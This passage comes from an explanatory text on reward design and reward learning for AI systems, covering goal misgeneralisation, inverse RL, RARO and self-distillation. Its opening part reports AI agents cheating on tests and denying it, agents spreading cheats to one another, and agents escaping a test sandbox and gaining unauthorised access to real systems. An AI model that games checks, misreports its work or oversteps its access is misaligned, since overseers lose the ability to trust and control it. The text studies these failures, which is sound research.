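| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Frequent cheating is therefore avoidable, though we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from better rewards, other training or safeguards added later. The estimates are also imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be about the same as that of GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon. A low rate can still matter, because at 0.8 percent, 10,000 runs would include about 80 with cheating.

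A rate measured in one setting also may not hold in another. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Most did not admit it when asked, so a user can't rely on the agent's own account.

Agents can also cheat more after seeing a teammate get away with it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of the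 agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. A developer who tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often a team of them will cheat.

The worst known incident began with an attempt to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their offline test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

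Learning to cheat in training can also affect behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misaligned behaviour increased clearly at about the point in training when models began to hack their rewards, and runs that never learned to hack showed no such increase. The timing alone doesn't prove that hacking was the cause. Faisal mentions a similar result in research that Anthropic published in August 2026, where models that had learned to cheat went on to more serious misbehaviour.

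When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, a method known as *inoculation prompting*, models that hacked scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that never did. This suggests that a model generalises from what hacking implies about its role, as well as from the hacking itself. The researchers then tried to teach a model the same idea in advance by training it on synthetic documents. The model professed the idea even in debates and under adversarial prompting, but this didn't prevent the wider misalignment. A faulty verifier can therefore do harm well beyond the tasks it scores, and a model's agreement with the right principle doesn't prove that a remedy works.

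### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Suppose the designer has now corrected the delivery reward. It gives 10 only when the recipient gets the parcel, subtracts 20 for breaking the vase and 1 for each step, and has no other gaps. In every training house, the recipient waits at the front door. A policy that looks for the recipient and a policy that looks for the front door earn the same return, so training does not favor the first.

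In a new house, the recipient is in the garden. The second policy takes an efficient route to the front door, avoids the vase and leaves the parcel there, though nobody is there to receive it. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, where a policy acts competently in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes it from *capability misgeneralisation*, where the policy becomes incompetent, for example by walking into walls.

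One can distinguish goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking by scoring the failure with the written reward. Breaking the vase returned 6 under the original reward, the best score available, so that reward was at fault. Leaving the parcel at an empty door after six steps returns −6 under the corrected reward. Because the reward already penalises this failure, rewriting it wouldn't help, and the policy has to change instead.

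*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco and colleagues, demonstrated the problem in Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels that help agents learn to generalise. In one game, the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. More varied training levels reduced the problem because they let the agent distinguish the coin from its usual location.

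A little variety in the training houses may not be enough. Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 houses the recipient is in the garden, eight steps away, and a run ends when the robot puts the parcel down. In that house, looking for the recipient returns 2 and going to the front door returns −6, a difference of 8. Averaged over all the houses, the front-door policy falls 0.008 short of the best possible return. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible return, which most researchers would consider excellent, can still produce the front-door policy.

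*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation remains possible when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret in any environment. The front-door policy has a regret of 8 in the garden house, however rare such houses are, so minimising the largest regret rules it out. In tests on randomly generated grid worlds, ordinary training on random environments produced goal misgeneralisation. Methods that select environments by regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy they were looking for. They also can't protect against a situation that no available training environment contains, such as a person in the garden if the designer's generator never puts anyone there.

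Policies trained on a learned reward have the same problem. A reward, learned or written, affects a policy only through the situations the policy meets in training. Even if IRL had recovered the recipient's importance perfectly, both delivery policies would have earned the same return in the training houses. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* relays a conjecture that InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI trained on a reward learned from human comparisons, had learned the wrong goal from an adequate reward. The model competently answered questions its developers didn't want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes, though a flawed reward would also explain this.

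Learning the reward adds a second place where the error can occur. If every demonstration ends at the front door, the learned reward may itself be tied to the door. Retraining in the new house then doesn't help, and the test described above fails too, because leaving the parcel at the empty door gets a high learned score. A correct written reward still gives −6 there, so a designer who can compute it in the new house can notice the failure and train again. If the learned reward is wrong, better planning may make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that an agent with a biased reward and a better model of its environment will pursue the wrong goal more competently.

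### Reading and repairing the reward

The best argument for a fixed reward is that people can read it. The original delivery reward has two terms, and anyone can see that neither involves the vase. On one problem in SWE-bench Verified, reviewers could trace the rejection of valid fixes to the name `get_annotation`, because the tests are short programs with explicit requirements. Nobody could read the 360 million numbers in Google's learned road reward this way. A written reward is also easy to repair, since the designer can add a line and retrain.

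Reading takes a lot of work, however, and can still miss flaws. SWE-bench Verified was itself the product of a repair. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems and 500 were kept, but many of the flaws remained. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every published leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements of its tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. A developer could keep the same record for the verifiers used in training, where an unnoticed fault affects the model as well as its score.

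A reader can also understand every term of a reward without foreseeing which behaviour maximises the total. Suppose the delivery robot's designer adds 3 for each step closer to the recipient, to speed up learning. After the step cost, the robot gains 2 for a step closer and loses 1 for a step away. Stepping forward and back therefore gains 1 per pair of steps, and if there is no time limit, the robot can collect more reward by pacing forever than by delivering the parcel. Potential shaping would avoid this, because a step back would subtract the bonus for the step forward.

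In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) found that experts often make this kind of mistake, judging how good each action is in each state although the algorithm maximises cumulative reward. They also found that rewards can overfit. Designers usually adjust a reward until one algorithm learns well from it, and the result may work badly with other algorithms or settings. A repaired reward therefore needs testing with a newly trained policy, and preferably a different algorithm, much as a learned reward does.

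Feedback on the policy's behaviour can make repair more systematic. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses such feedback to correct a flawed written reward. It proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as a reference policy under the true reward. This rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it. If the reference policy walks round the vase and delivers the parcel, the new policy is guaranteed to do no worse overall, but it may do no better.

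Repair also depends on someone noticing the fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cybersecurity safeguards for an evaluation, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company was fixing or removing training environments that encourage such behaviour, but warned that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

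AI systems could do much of the auditing. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured the share of errors that language models catch in economics papers that evaluate policies. On papers with a single error, the share rose from about 30 percent with the first reasoning models to 99 percent with the best model in July 2026. Such a checker would be very useful for finished work, but if it were used as a training reward, it would still miss the errors in about 100 of every 10,000 faulty papers, and training would reinforce whatever those 100 had in common. The 99 percent also needn't hold for papers by a model that has learned to get past the checker.

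Formal proof checking comes closest to a complete specification. The designer writes a mathematical statement in a formal language, and a small program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. If the aim is to prove that statement, the reward leaves out nothing that matters to the designer. The program accepts a correct proof even if its method is unusual, and a proof that is valid in training is also valid outside it.

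Apart from bugs in the checker, the remaining weak point is the statement to be proved. If someone means to ask about all even numbers but accidentally writes "numbers that are both even and odd", any conclusion about them is provable, because no such numbers exist. A model under training may well find such a proof, and the checker will correctly accept it. Readers can catch the mistake by reading one line, which is much easier than examining a proof of several hundred pages. The checker also does not measure whether the proof is clear or the theorem interesting, so a designer who wants those qualities needs another reward for them.

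After training, a proof checker can also run on every proof the model produces. The user then has to trust only the statement and the checker, even if the policy has learned a strange goal or would cheat given the chance. Software tests give the same assurance only as far as they cover what the user needs. Checking the delivery robot after each run is too late to stop it from breaking the vase.

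## Learned and fixed rewards compared in language models

Language models allow the most direct comparison of learned and fixed rewards. Researchers can train the same model on the same mathematics problems, once with a verifier that checks each answer and once with only an expert's answers. For tasks such as writing poems, which no program can check, they can at least compare a learned reward with supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

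### A critic that compares two answers

Many datasets contain an expert's answers but not the reasoning behind them. A model that reasons before answering could reach the same answer through a vast number of chains of reasoning, so fine-tuning it to make the expert's answer likely would require summing the probabilities of all of them. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids this sum by inferring a reward. As in maximum entropy IRL, the method raises the reward of the expert's answers and lowers the reward of the model's own answers, so the model only has to produce samples.

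The reward comes from a critic, a language model that reads answers and reasons in writing before it judges them. At first the critic saw one answer at a time and guessed whether the expert or the model had written it. As with GAIL's discriminator, this reward stops being informative once the model matches the expert. The final method, RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization), instead shows the critic two answers to the same question and lets it declare a tie. One round of training on a mathematical task goes as follows:

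1. The model writes 16 answers to each question in a batch.
2. The critic compares each answer with the expert's and either picks the one it thinks the expert wrote or declares a tie.
3. The model's answer gets a reward of 1 if the critic mistakes it for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie, and 0 if the critic identifies the expert.
4. The critic judges a further set of pairs, half from the current round and half from a *replay buffer*, a store of all earlier answers. It gets 1 for identifying the expert, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake.
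5. A single GRPO update trains on both sets of results, because the same network acts as both model and critic.

With these values, the critic gets a higher expected reward by declaring a tie whenever its chance of identifying the expert is below 55 percent. Ties also make the model's reward steadier, because when two answers are equally good, a guessing critic would give the model 0 or 1 at random, while a tie always gives it 0.6. After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie in around 70 percent of its judgements.

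### How close RARO comes to a verifier

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks with models from the Qwen2.5 family. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. For example, 19, 11, 48 and 6 can be combined as 48/(19 − (11 + 6)). The demonstrations were GPT-5's solutions. DeepMath contains about 103,000 general mathematics problems, and the demonstrations were only the final answers. For poetry, they used about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a prompt to match each one. GPT-5 also judged whether the model's poem was better than the original.

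The table shows the percentage of correct answers, or of wins against the original poem.

| Task | Parameters, billions | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5 | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | 1.5 | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath | 3 | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath | 7 | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 7.8 | – |
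| Poetry | 3 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 17.2 | – |
| Poetry | 7 | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

RARO falls 3.3 points short of the verifier on Countdown and 6.7 to 9.6 points short on DeepMath. The gap is probably larger on DeepMath because checking an answer there may require solving the problem, while a critic can check a Countdown answer with a line of arithmetic.

On DeepMath, the expert's answer is the reference answer that the verifier compares against, so the critic can declare a tie when the model's answer matches it, without knowing any mathematics. The mathematical results therefore don't show that RARO can learn without the information a verifier uses. Poetry is a better test of learning without a verifier. On poetry, the largest model won four times as often after RARO as after supervised fine-tuning, but it still won only a quarter of the comparisons, all judged by a single language model.

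RARO also trains more slowly. A training step took 310 seconds on Countdown and 330 on DeepMath, compared with 270 and 250 for the verifier. RARO needs more steps too, because the critic has to learn to tell answers apart before its rewards are useful.

Neither reward guaranteed stable training. On Countdown, the 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller one with both methods, reaching 53.5 percent accuracy with the verifier and 49.7 percent with RARO. In both cases, accuracy rose and then fell during training. Cai and colleagues have no definite explanation. RARO was stable on DeepMath, but in poetry the rewards of both the model and the critic repeatedly rose and fell while quality slowly improved.

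### What each stabiliser prevents

To find out which parts of RARO matter, Cai and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the smallest model on DeepMath.

| Part removed | Accuracy, percent | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | – |
| Shared network | 39.4 | – |
| Tie option | 38.6 | – |
| Comparison with the expert's answer | 36.9 | The model's reward fluctuated widely |
| Critic's written reasoning | 35.9 | The critic always declared a tie |
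| Replay buffer | 35.4 | The critic's reward swung wildly after about 300 steps, then it always declared a tie |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the effects of the shared network and the tie option could be due to chance. Removing any of the other three parts brings accuracy close to the 35.7 percent of supervised fine-tuning.

Without the replay buffer, the model cycled through a fixed set of tricks for fooling the critic, reusing an old one once the critic could no longer detect it. AIRL also stores earlier examples to prevent this.

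### Adding structure to the reward

A critic can also learn to recognise the expert's style and ignore the quality of the reasoning. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address this by changing the examples the critic learns to distinguish. The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the same final answer. The negative examples are the model's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with deliberate errors, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. Both groups therefore contain text in the expert's style and in the model's.

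A classifier then scores the tokens, and AIRL's formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, converts its output $D$ into a reward. The researchers tried scoring only the last token, every fifteenth token, or every token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of their tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects.

| Model and dataset | Supervised fine-tuning | Last token | Every 15th token | Every token | Verifier |
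|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |

The best learned reward beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. This count slightly favors the method because it uses the best of three versions each time. The verifier beat the best learned reward in all nine combinations, by 1 to 5 points. Scoring every token was the least stable choice, because the classifier's mistakes about individual tokens directly affected the policy's reward. In some runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

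The method assumes that a good solution ends with the expert's answer. In a separate test on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 56 percent with this assumption and 31 percent without it. Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as needing no external verifier, but they do use a simple mathematical verifier to check whether two final answers agree. They use this check to sort the classifier's training examples, not as the reward.

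Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, keep more of the classical theory and assume a maximum entropy expert. To avoid training a new policy after every change to the reward, they sample solutions from the current policy and give each solution $\tau$ the weight

$$w(\tau) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{\pi(\tau)}.$$

Suppose one solution has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2, and another has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.4. Their weights are 13.6 and 2.5, so the first counts for 84 percent of the average. The current policy produces good solutions less often than the best noisy policy for that reward would, and the weights correct for this.

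In rePIRL's main experiments, the learned reward supplements a verifier's score, with a weight of only 0.05 or 0.1 against the verifier's 1. The verifier also sorts the training data, so that the model's correct solutions count as expert examples and only its incorrect ones count as policy examples. Wu and colleagues found that this sorting made training considerably more stable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the demonstrations, four for each of 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 coding problems. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematical and two coding benchmarks.

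| Model and subject | Before training | Cloning | Verifier alone | Verifier and learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 28.4 | 20.6 | 31.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, coding | 22.5 | 21.4 | 24.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 30.5 | 25.7 | 38.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 34.0 | 31.5 | 35.5 | 39.8 |

Cloning made both models worse, while the reward learned from the same demonstrations improved on the verifier. For the smaller model, training on mathematics took 13.3 hours, compared with 9 hours with the verifier alone.

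PARED, from *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), is the most restrictive design. Its discriminator takes only eight numbers as input for each response, which describe the response's length, its mix of topics, and another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward combines these features, their squares and their pairwise products, with 44 weights that a person can read. It can't learn the expert's style, or anything else the designer left out, except where it affects one of the eight numbers.

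PARED trained a model to answer questions in a way that suits either an adult or a child, following 4,000 demonstrations by GPT-5.1. No verifier exists for this task, but the researchers compared the learned reward with a fixed one, the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. The table shows how often another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the trained policy's response above the original model's, excluding ties.

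| Model and starting point | No further training | Fixed reward | PARED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | – | 72.4 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after supervised fine-tuning | 79.0 | 73.8 | 85.8 |
| Gemma 3-4B, after supervised fine-tuning | 50.1 | 75.9 | 61.8 |

Learning the feature weights made no difference for the original Qwen model. It helped a lot after fine-tuning, where the fixed reward undid some of what the model had learned. But the fixed reward did much better with Gemma, so these results don't favour either type of reward overall.

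### Using the reward again

A learned reward has an advantage over imitation if it remains useful after training, for example to choose the best of several answers or to train another model.

RARO's critic can choose among answers through a knockout tournament. With 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, the tournament raised the largest model's accuracy from 57.8 to 68.4 percent. However, Cai and colleagues report that the critic may pick very different answers at different points in training, and that they could not extract a stable set of criteria from its written explanations.

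Fanconi and colleagues' token classifier improved the choice among 16 solutions in 26 of 27 tests. They also used classifiers to rank solutions written by a different model, often on a different dataset, and accuracy rose by 1.9 to 13.0 points in all 18 combinations. The classifier can also help find errors. When the researchers planted a mistake in a correct solution, the reward's sharpest drop came within seven tokens of the mistake in up to 86 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent by chance.

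Choosing among existing answers is an easier test than training a new policy, because a policy in training can find answers that the reward scores too highly. Wu and colleagues ran the harder test by freezing their learned reward and using it to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, without a verifier. The new policy did about as well as one trained with a verifier. This is the closest any of these studies comes to reward transfer, but the new problems resembled the old ones, the new policy started from the same model as before, and a verifier had helped train the reward.

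PARED shows how a frozen reward can fail. The fitted weights gave higher rewards to longer responses. With the reward frozen, a fine-tuned Qwen model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end of training, the discriminator scored an expert's response above the model's only about 8 percent of the time. The model's win rate was 58.1 percent, compared with 85.8 percent when the researchers kept refitting the reward during training.

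This is reward hacking, and it was easy to trace because the reward's weights are readable. Without length as a feature, the frozen reward gave a win rate of 83.7 percent and the refitted one 84.6 percent. A similar flaw in RARO's critic would be much harder to find, because nobody can list what the critic responds to.

### Self-distillation as an implicit reward

Self-distillation trains a language model without training a separate reward. In Shenfeld and colleagues' method, a single model acts as both student and teacher. The student is given a question and writes an answer. The teacher is given the same question together with an expert's answer, and computes how likely it would be to write each token of the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The training is on-policy because it uses answers the student wrote.

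Shenfeld and colleagues show that this amounts to maximising a reward. Let $\pi_k$ be the current student, $x$ the question and $y$ an answer. A cautious update looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y,x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where the second term penalises moving away from the current student. The solution multiplies the student's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

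$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y,x)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y,x) = \beta\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it doesn't affect which answer is best, and $\beta$ only changes the scale. What remains unknown is the improved policy $\pi^*$. The *in-context assumption* is that the model already behaves like $\pi^*$ when it can see a demonstration $c$, so that $\pi^*(y \mid x) \approx \pi(y \mid x, c)$. The reward is then

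$$r(y,x,c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x).$$

If the student names the right software tool with probability 0.2 and the demonstration raises this to 0.8, the reward for naming that tool is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the demonstration lowers the probability of a wrong tool from 0.6 to 0.1, the reward for naming it is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.79. The reward averaged over the student's own answers is the negative of the KL divergence from student to teacher, so increasing this average brings the student closer to the teacher.

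The derivation reveals little about what the expert wants, because replacing the teacher with any other policy would also produce a reward of this form. Similarly, the logarithm of an expert's policy is always a reward that fits the expert perfectly. This reward also cannot be used elsewhere on its own, because it needs a demonstration for every question and is zero for every answer once the student matches the teacher.

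Shenfeld and colleagues partly tested the in-context assumption on ToolAlpaca, a dataset in which a model has to choose the right call to a software tool. Qwen2.5-7B solved 42 percent of the problems on its own and 100 percent as the teacher, when it was given a demonstration. The teacher could have copied the right call from the demonstration, so the researchers read 50 of its chains of reasoning, and all were valid. The assumption also requires the teacher to stay close to the original model. Its KL divergence from that model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

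Models often learned better with this method than with supervised fine-tuning. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89 percent of new questions fully correctly, compared with 80 percent for fine-tuning. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, the figures were 98 and 80 percent. The model also retained more of its earlier skills than it did with fine-tuning. But training took about four times as long, and the benefit depends on how well the model learns from examples. On science questions, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse with this method than with fine-tuning, while a 7-billion-parameter model did 4 points better and a 14-billion-parameter model did 7 points better.

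The derivation by Shenfeld and colleagues leads to the divergence from student to teacher, but their algorithm uses the divergence from teacher to student because it gave the best results. The experiments therefore support the algorithm more than the claim that it is a form of IRL.

### When seeing the answer makes a bad teacher

Several papers published in 2026 challenge the assumption that a model with extra information is a good teacher. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, point out that the teacher's score measures how much the extra information changes the model's expectations, whereas a useful reward would measure how much a token improves the chance of a correct answer. The two can disagree, for example when a solution is correct but phrased differently from the hint.

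They tested a related method on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The method scored each token by comparing how likely it was after a helpful explanation with how likely it was after a plausible but wrong one. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one 50.5 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Training with the verifier alone reached 64.2 percent accuracy, while five ways of adding the token scores reached 24.2 to 33.9 percent.

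The score worked much better on biology questions, where the teacher saw the correct answer. It ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones 81 to 92 percent of the time, and the trained model's accuracy rose by 26.8 to 28.0 percent. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether the score ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones before training on it. The check requires some problems with known answers, but far fewer than training with a verifier does.

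*Thinking models* write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, and all five became less accurate on competition mathematics after self-distillation with full solutions. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 37.2 to 30.8 percent, and the least affected, OLMo-7B-Think, fell from 61.2 to 60.4 percent. The losses appeared mainly when the models had room for long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better.

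A further experiment suggests that showing the teacher the solution causes the harm. Accuracy rose to 39.2 percent when a larger model taught Qwen3-1.7B without seeing solutions, but fell to 35.0 percent when the same teacher could see them. A teacher that can see the solution doesn't need to check its reasoning, so it penalises words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often come just before a model corrects itself. The student learns to write shorter answers with less checking, even though it won't have the solution at test time. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage.

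Self-distillation doesn't always harm thinking models. Shenfeld and colleagues used it to raise the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions from 31.2 to 43.7 percent, while supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 23.5 percent. Their demonstrations had no written reasoning, which may have left the model freer to reason in its own way.

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review this research and identify its main failure as *collapse*, in which a model gradually loses the variety of its reasoning. They also correct a common claim about efficiency. The paper that introduced on-policy self-distillation for mathematical reasoning matched or exceeded GRPO using one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, where GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens. But each training step does more computation on those tokens. At an equal budget, a step took 20.6 seconds,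 compared with 11.2 for GRPO, so any time saved comes from needing fewer steps.

### What the comparisons measured

Nearly all of these experiments measured accuracy or win rates, and small differences in these scores mean little. Robert and Qader note that AIME has only 30 questions, so one question changes the score by more than 3 points, and two runs that differ only in their random seed can be 15 points apart. Even a random reward can raise scores in Qwen models, though not in Llama or OLMo. Most of the positive results above come from Qwen models, and both cases where Fanconi and colleagues' learned reward did worse than supervised fine-tuning used Llama.

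The larger differences are more informative. In the direct comparisons, training with the verifier always led to higher accuracy than training with RARO or the token classifier. Learned rewards usually did better than supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, but only with measures to keep training stable, such as replay buffers, refitting, or a check on the final answer.

The studies provide much less evidence on whether the rewards transfer. Only Wu and colleagues trained a fresh policy; the other policies in these comparisons trained alongside their rewards. Ranking another model's answers is a weaker test of transfer. Writing text also avoids changing dynamics, one of the main difficulties of transfer, because adding a token to an answer has the same effect in every task. An agent that uses software tools or controls a robot does face changing dynamics, and none of these experiments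 tested a learned reward under such a change.

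## Keeping a task reward and learning the rest from demonstrations

A designer can often write a reward for the task but can't list everything a careful person avoids while doing it. One option is to keep that reward and use demonstrations only to learn what it leaves out. This leaves less to infer than ordinary IRL does, and the expert's behaviour can still correct some of the designer's omissions.

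### What a detour reveals

The delivery robot from the earlier example gets 10 for a delivery and −1 for each step. The 4-step route breaks a vase and the 6-step route avoids it. Suppose the designer keeps both terms and adds an unknown penalty $p$ for breaking the vase. If an expert takes the longer route, then

$$10 - 6 \ge 10 - 4 - p, \quad \text{so} \quad p \ge 2.$$

The detour sets a lower limit on the penalty but no upper limit. It doesn't show whether the expert would walk ten extra steps to save the vase, so a penalty just above 2 could be far too small for other houses.

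More demonstrations in the same house add little information. In the maximum entropy model with a noise level of 1, an expert choosing between these two routes takes the detour with probability $1/(1+e^{2-p})$.

| Penalty $p$ | Chance of one detour, percent | Chance of ten detours in ten runs, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 73 | 4 |
| 5 | 95 | 62 |
| 10 | 99.97 | 99.7 |

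Ten detours practically rule out a penalty of 2 but hardly distinguish 5 from 10. The probability of the detours keeps rising with $p$, so the maximum likelihood estimate is an infinite penalty, which amounts to a ban. Demonstrations in other houses can narrow the range. Ignoring noise, if the expert walks five extra steps to avoid the vase in a second house, $p$ is at least 5, and if the expert breaks the vase in a third house to save ten steps, $p$ is at most 10.

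### Finding what the expert refuses to do

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* assumes the task reward is known and infers what the expert avoids. Most methods look for *hard constraints*, which the expert never breaks, but some allow violations up to an average limit. Liu, Xu and colleagues explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that researchers usually assume the reward because many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations.

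Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the maximum entropy model of route choice. If $C$ is the set of forbidden states and actions, the probability of the demonstrations is

$$P(\mathcal D \mid C) = \prod_{\xi \in \mathcal D} \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi \text{ avoids } C} e^{\beta R(\xi)},$$

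or zero if any demonstration enters $C$. The known reward fixes the numerators, so a constraint can raise the probability only by removing paths from $Z(C)$. The best constraint removes the high-reward paths that the expert could have taken but didn't.

Suppose the house also has an 8-step route through the kitchen, which returns 2, and the expert always takes the 6-step detour. With $\beta = 1$ and no constraint, the model gives the detour a probability of 12 percent. Banning the vase's square raises this to 88 percent, while banning only the kitchen leaves it at 12 percent, so the ban on the vase's square explains the expert's choice better. But banning both raises the probability to 100 percent, even though the expert may have avoided the kitchen only because that route is longer.

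Banning everything the expert didn't do always maximises the likelihood. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm therefore adds one constraint at a time, choosing the one that removes the most probability, and stops when the fit improves by less than a threshold. With their preferred threshold of 0.1, the algorithm would still ban the kitchen here, because the second ban improves the fit by 0.127.

In one test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers first learned the task reward from walks without the obstacle, then inferred which one-foot squares the volunteers were avoiding. The method found the obstacle but also marked three squares that weren't part of it. In simulations, such false constraints became rarer with more demonstrations.

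The method can find a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it. If the expert breaks the vase once to save ten steps, the method can no longer ban the vase's square, even though this demonstration would supply the missing upper limit on the penalty.

### Training a constraint network

Checking states one at a time is impractical for a robot with continuous joint angles. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of constraints with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose output is close to 1 for permitted steps and close to 0 for forbidden ones. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

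$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[g(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[g(\tau)], \qquad g(\tau) = \sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(s,a).$$

The first average is over the expert's recordings, and the second is over runs of the noisily optimal policy under the current constraint. Training goes as follows:

1. Train a policy to maximise the task reward, with a bonus for randomness, while keeping its expected constraint cost below a small limit.
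2. Run the policy and record its steps.
3. Adjust the network to raise its output on the expert's steps and lower it on the policy's. An extra term pushes all outputs towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.
4. Repeat step 3 several times, reweighting the recorded steps to allow for the changed constraint. When the constraint has changed too much, return to step 1.

Step 1 uses an adjustable cost multiplier, which rises for as long as the policy breaks the limit. In a house with a five-step detour, the multiplier would rise until the robot walked round the vase. This fixes a penalty that is too small, but the robot would then walk any distance to save the vase and would deliver nothing if the vase blocked the only route.

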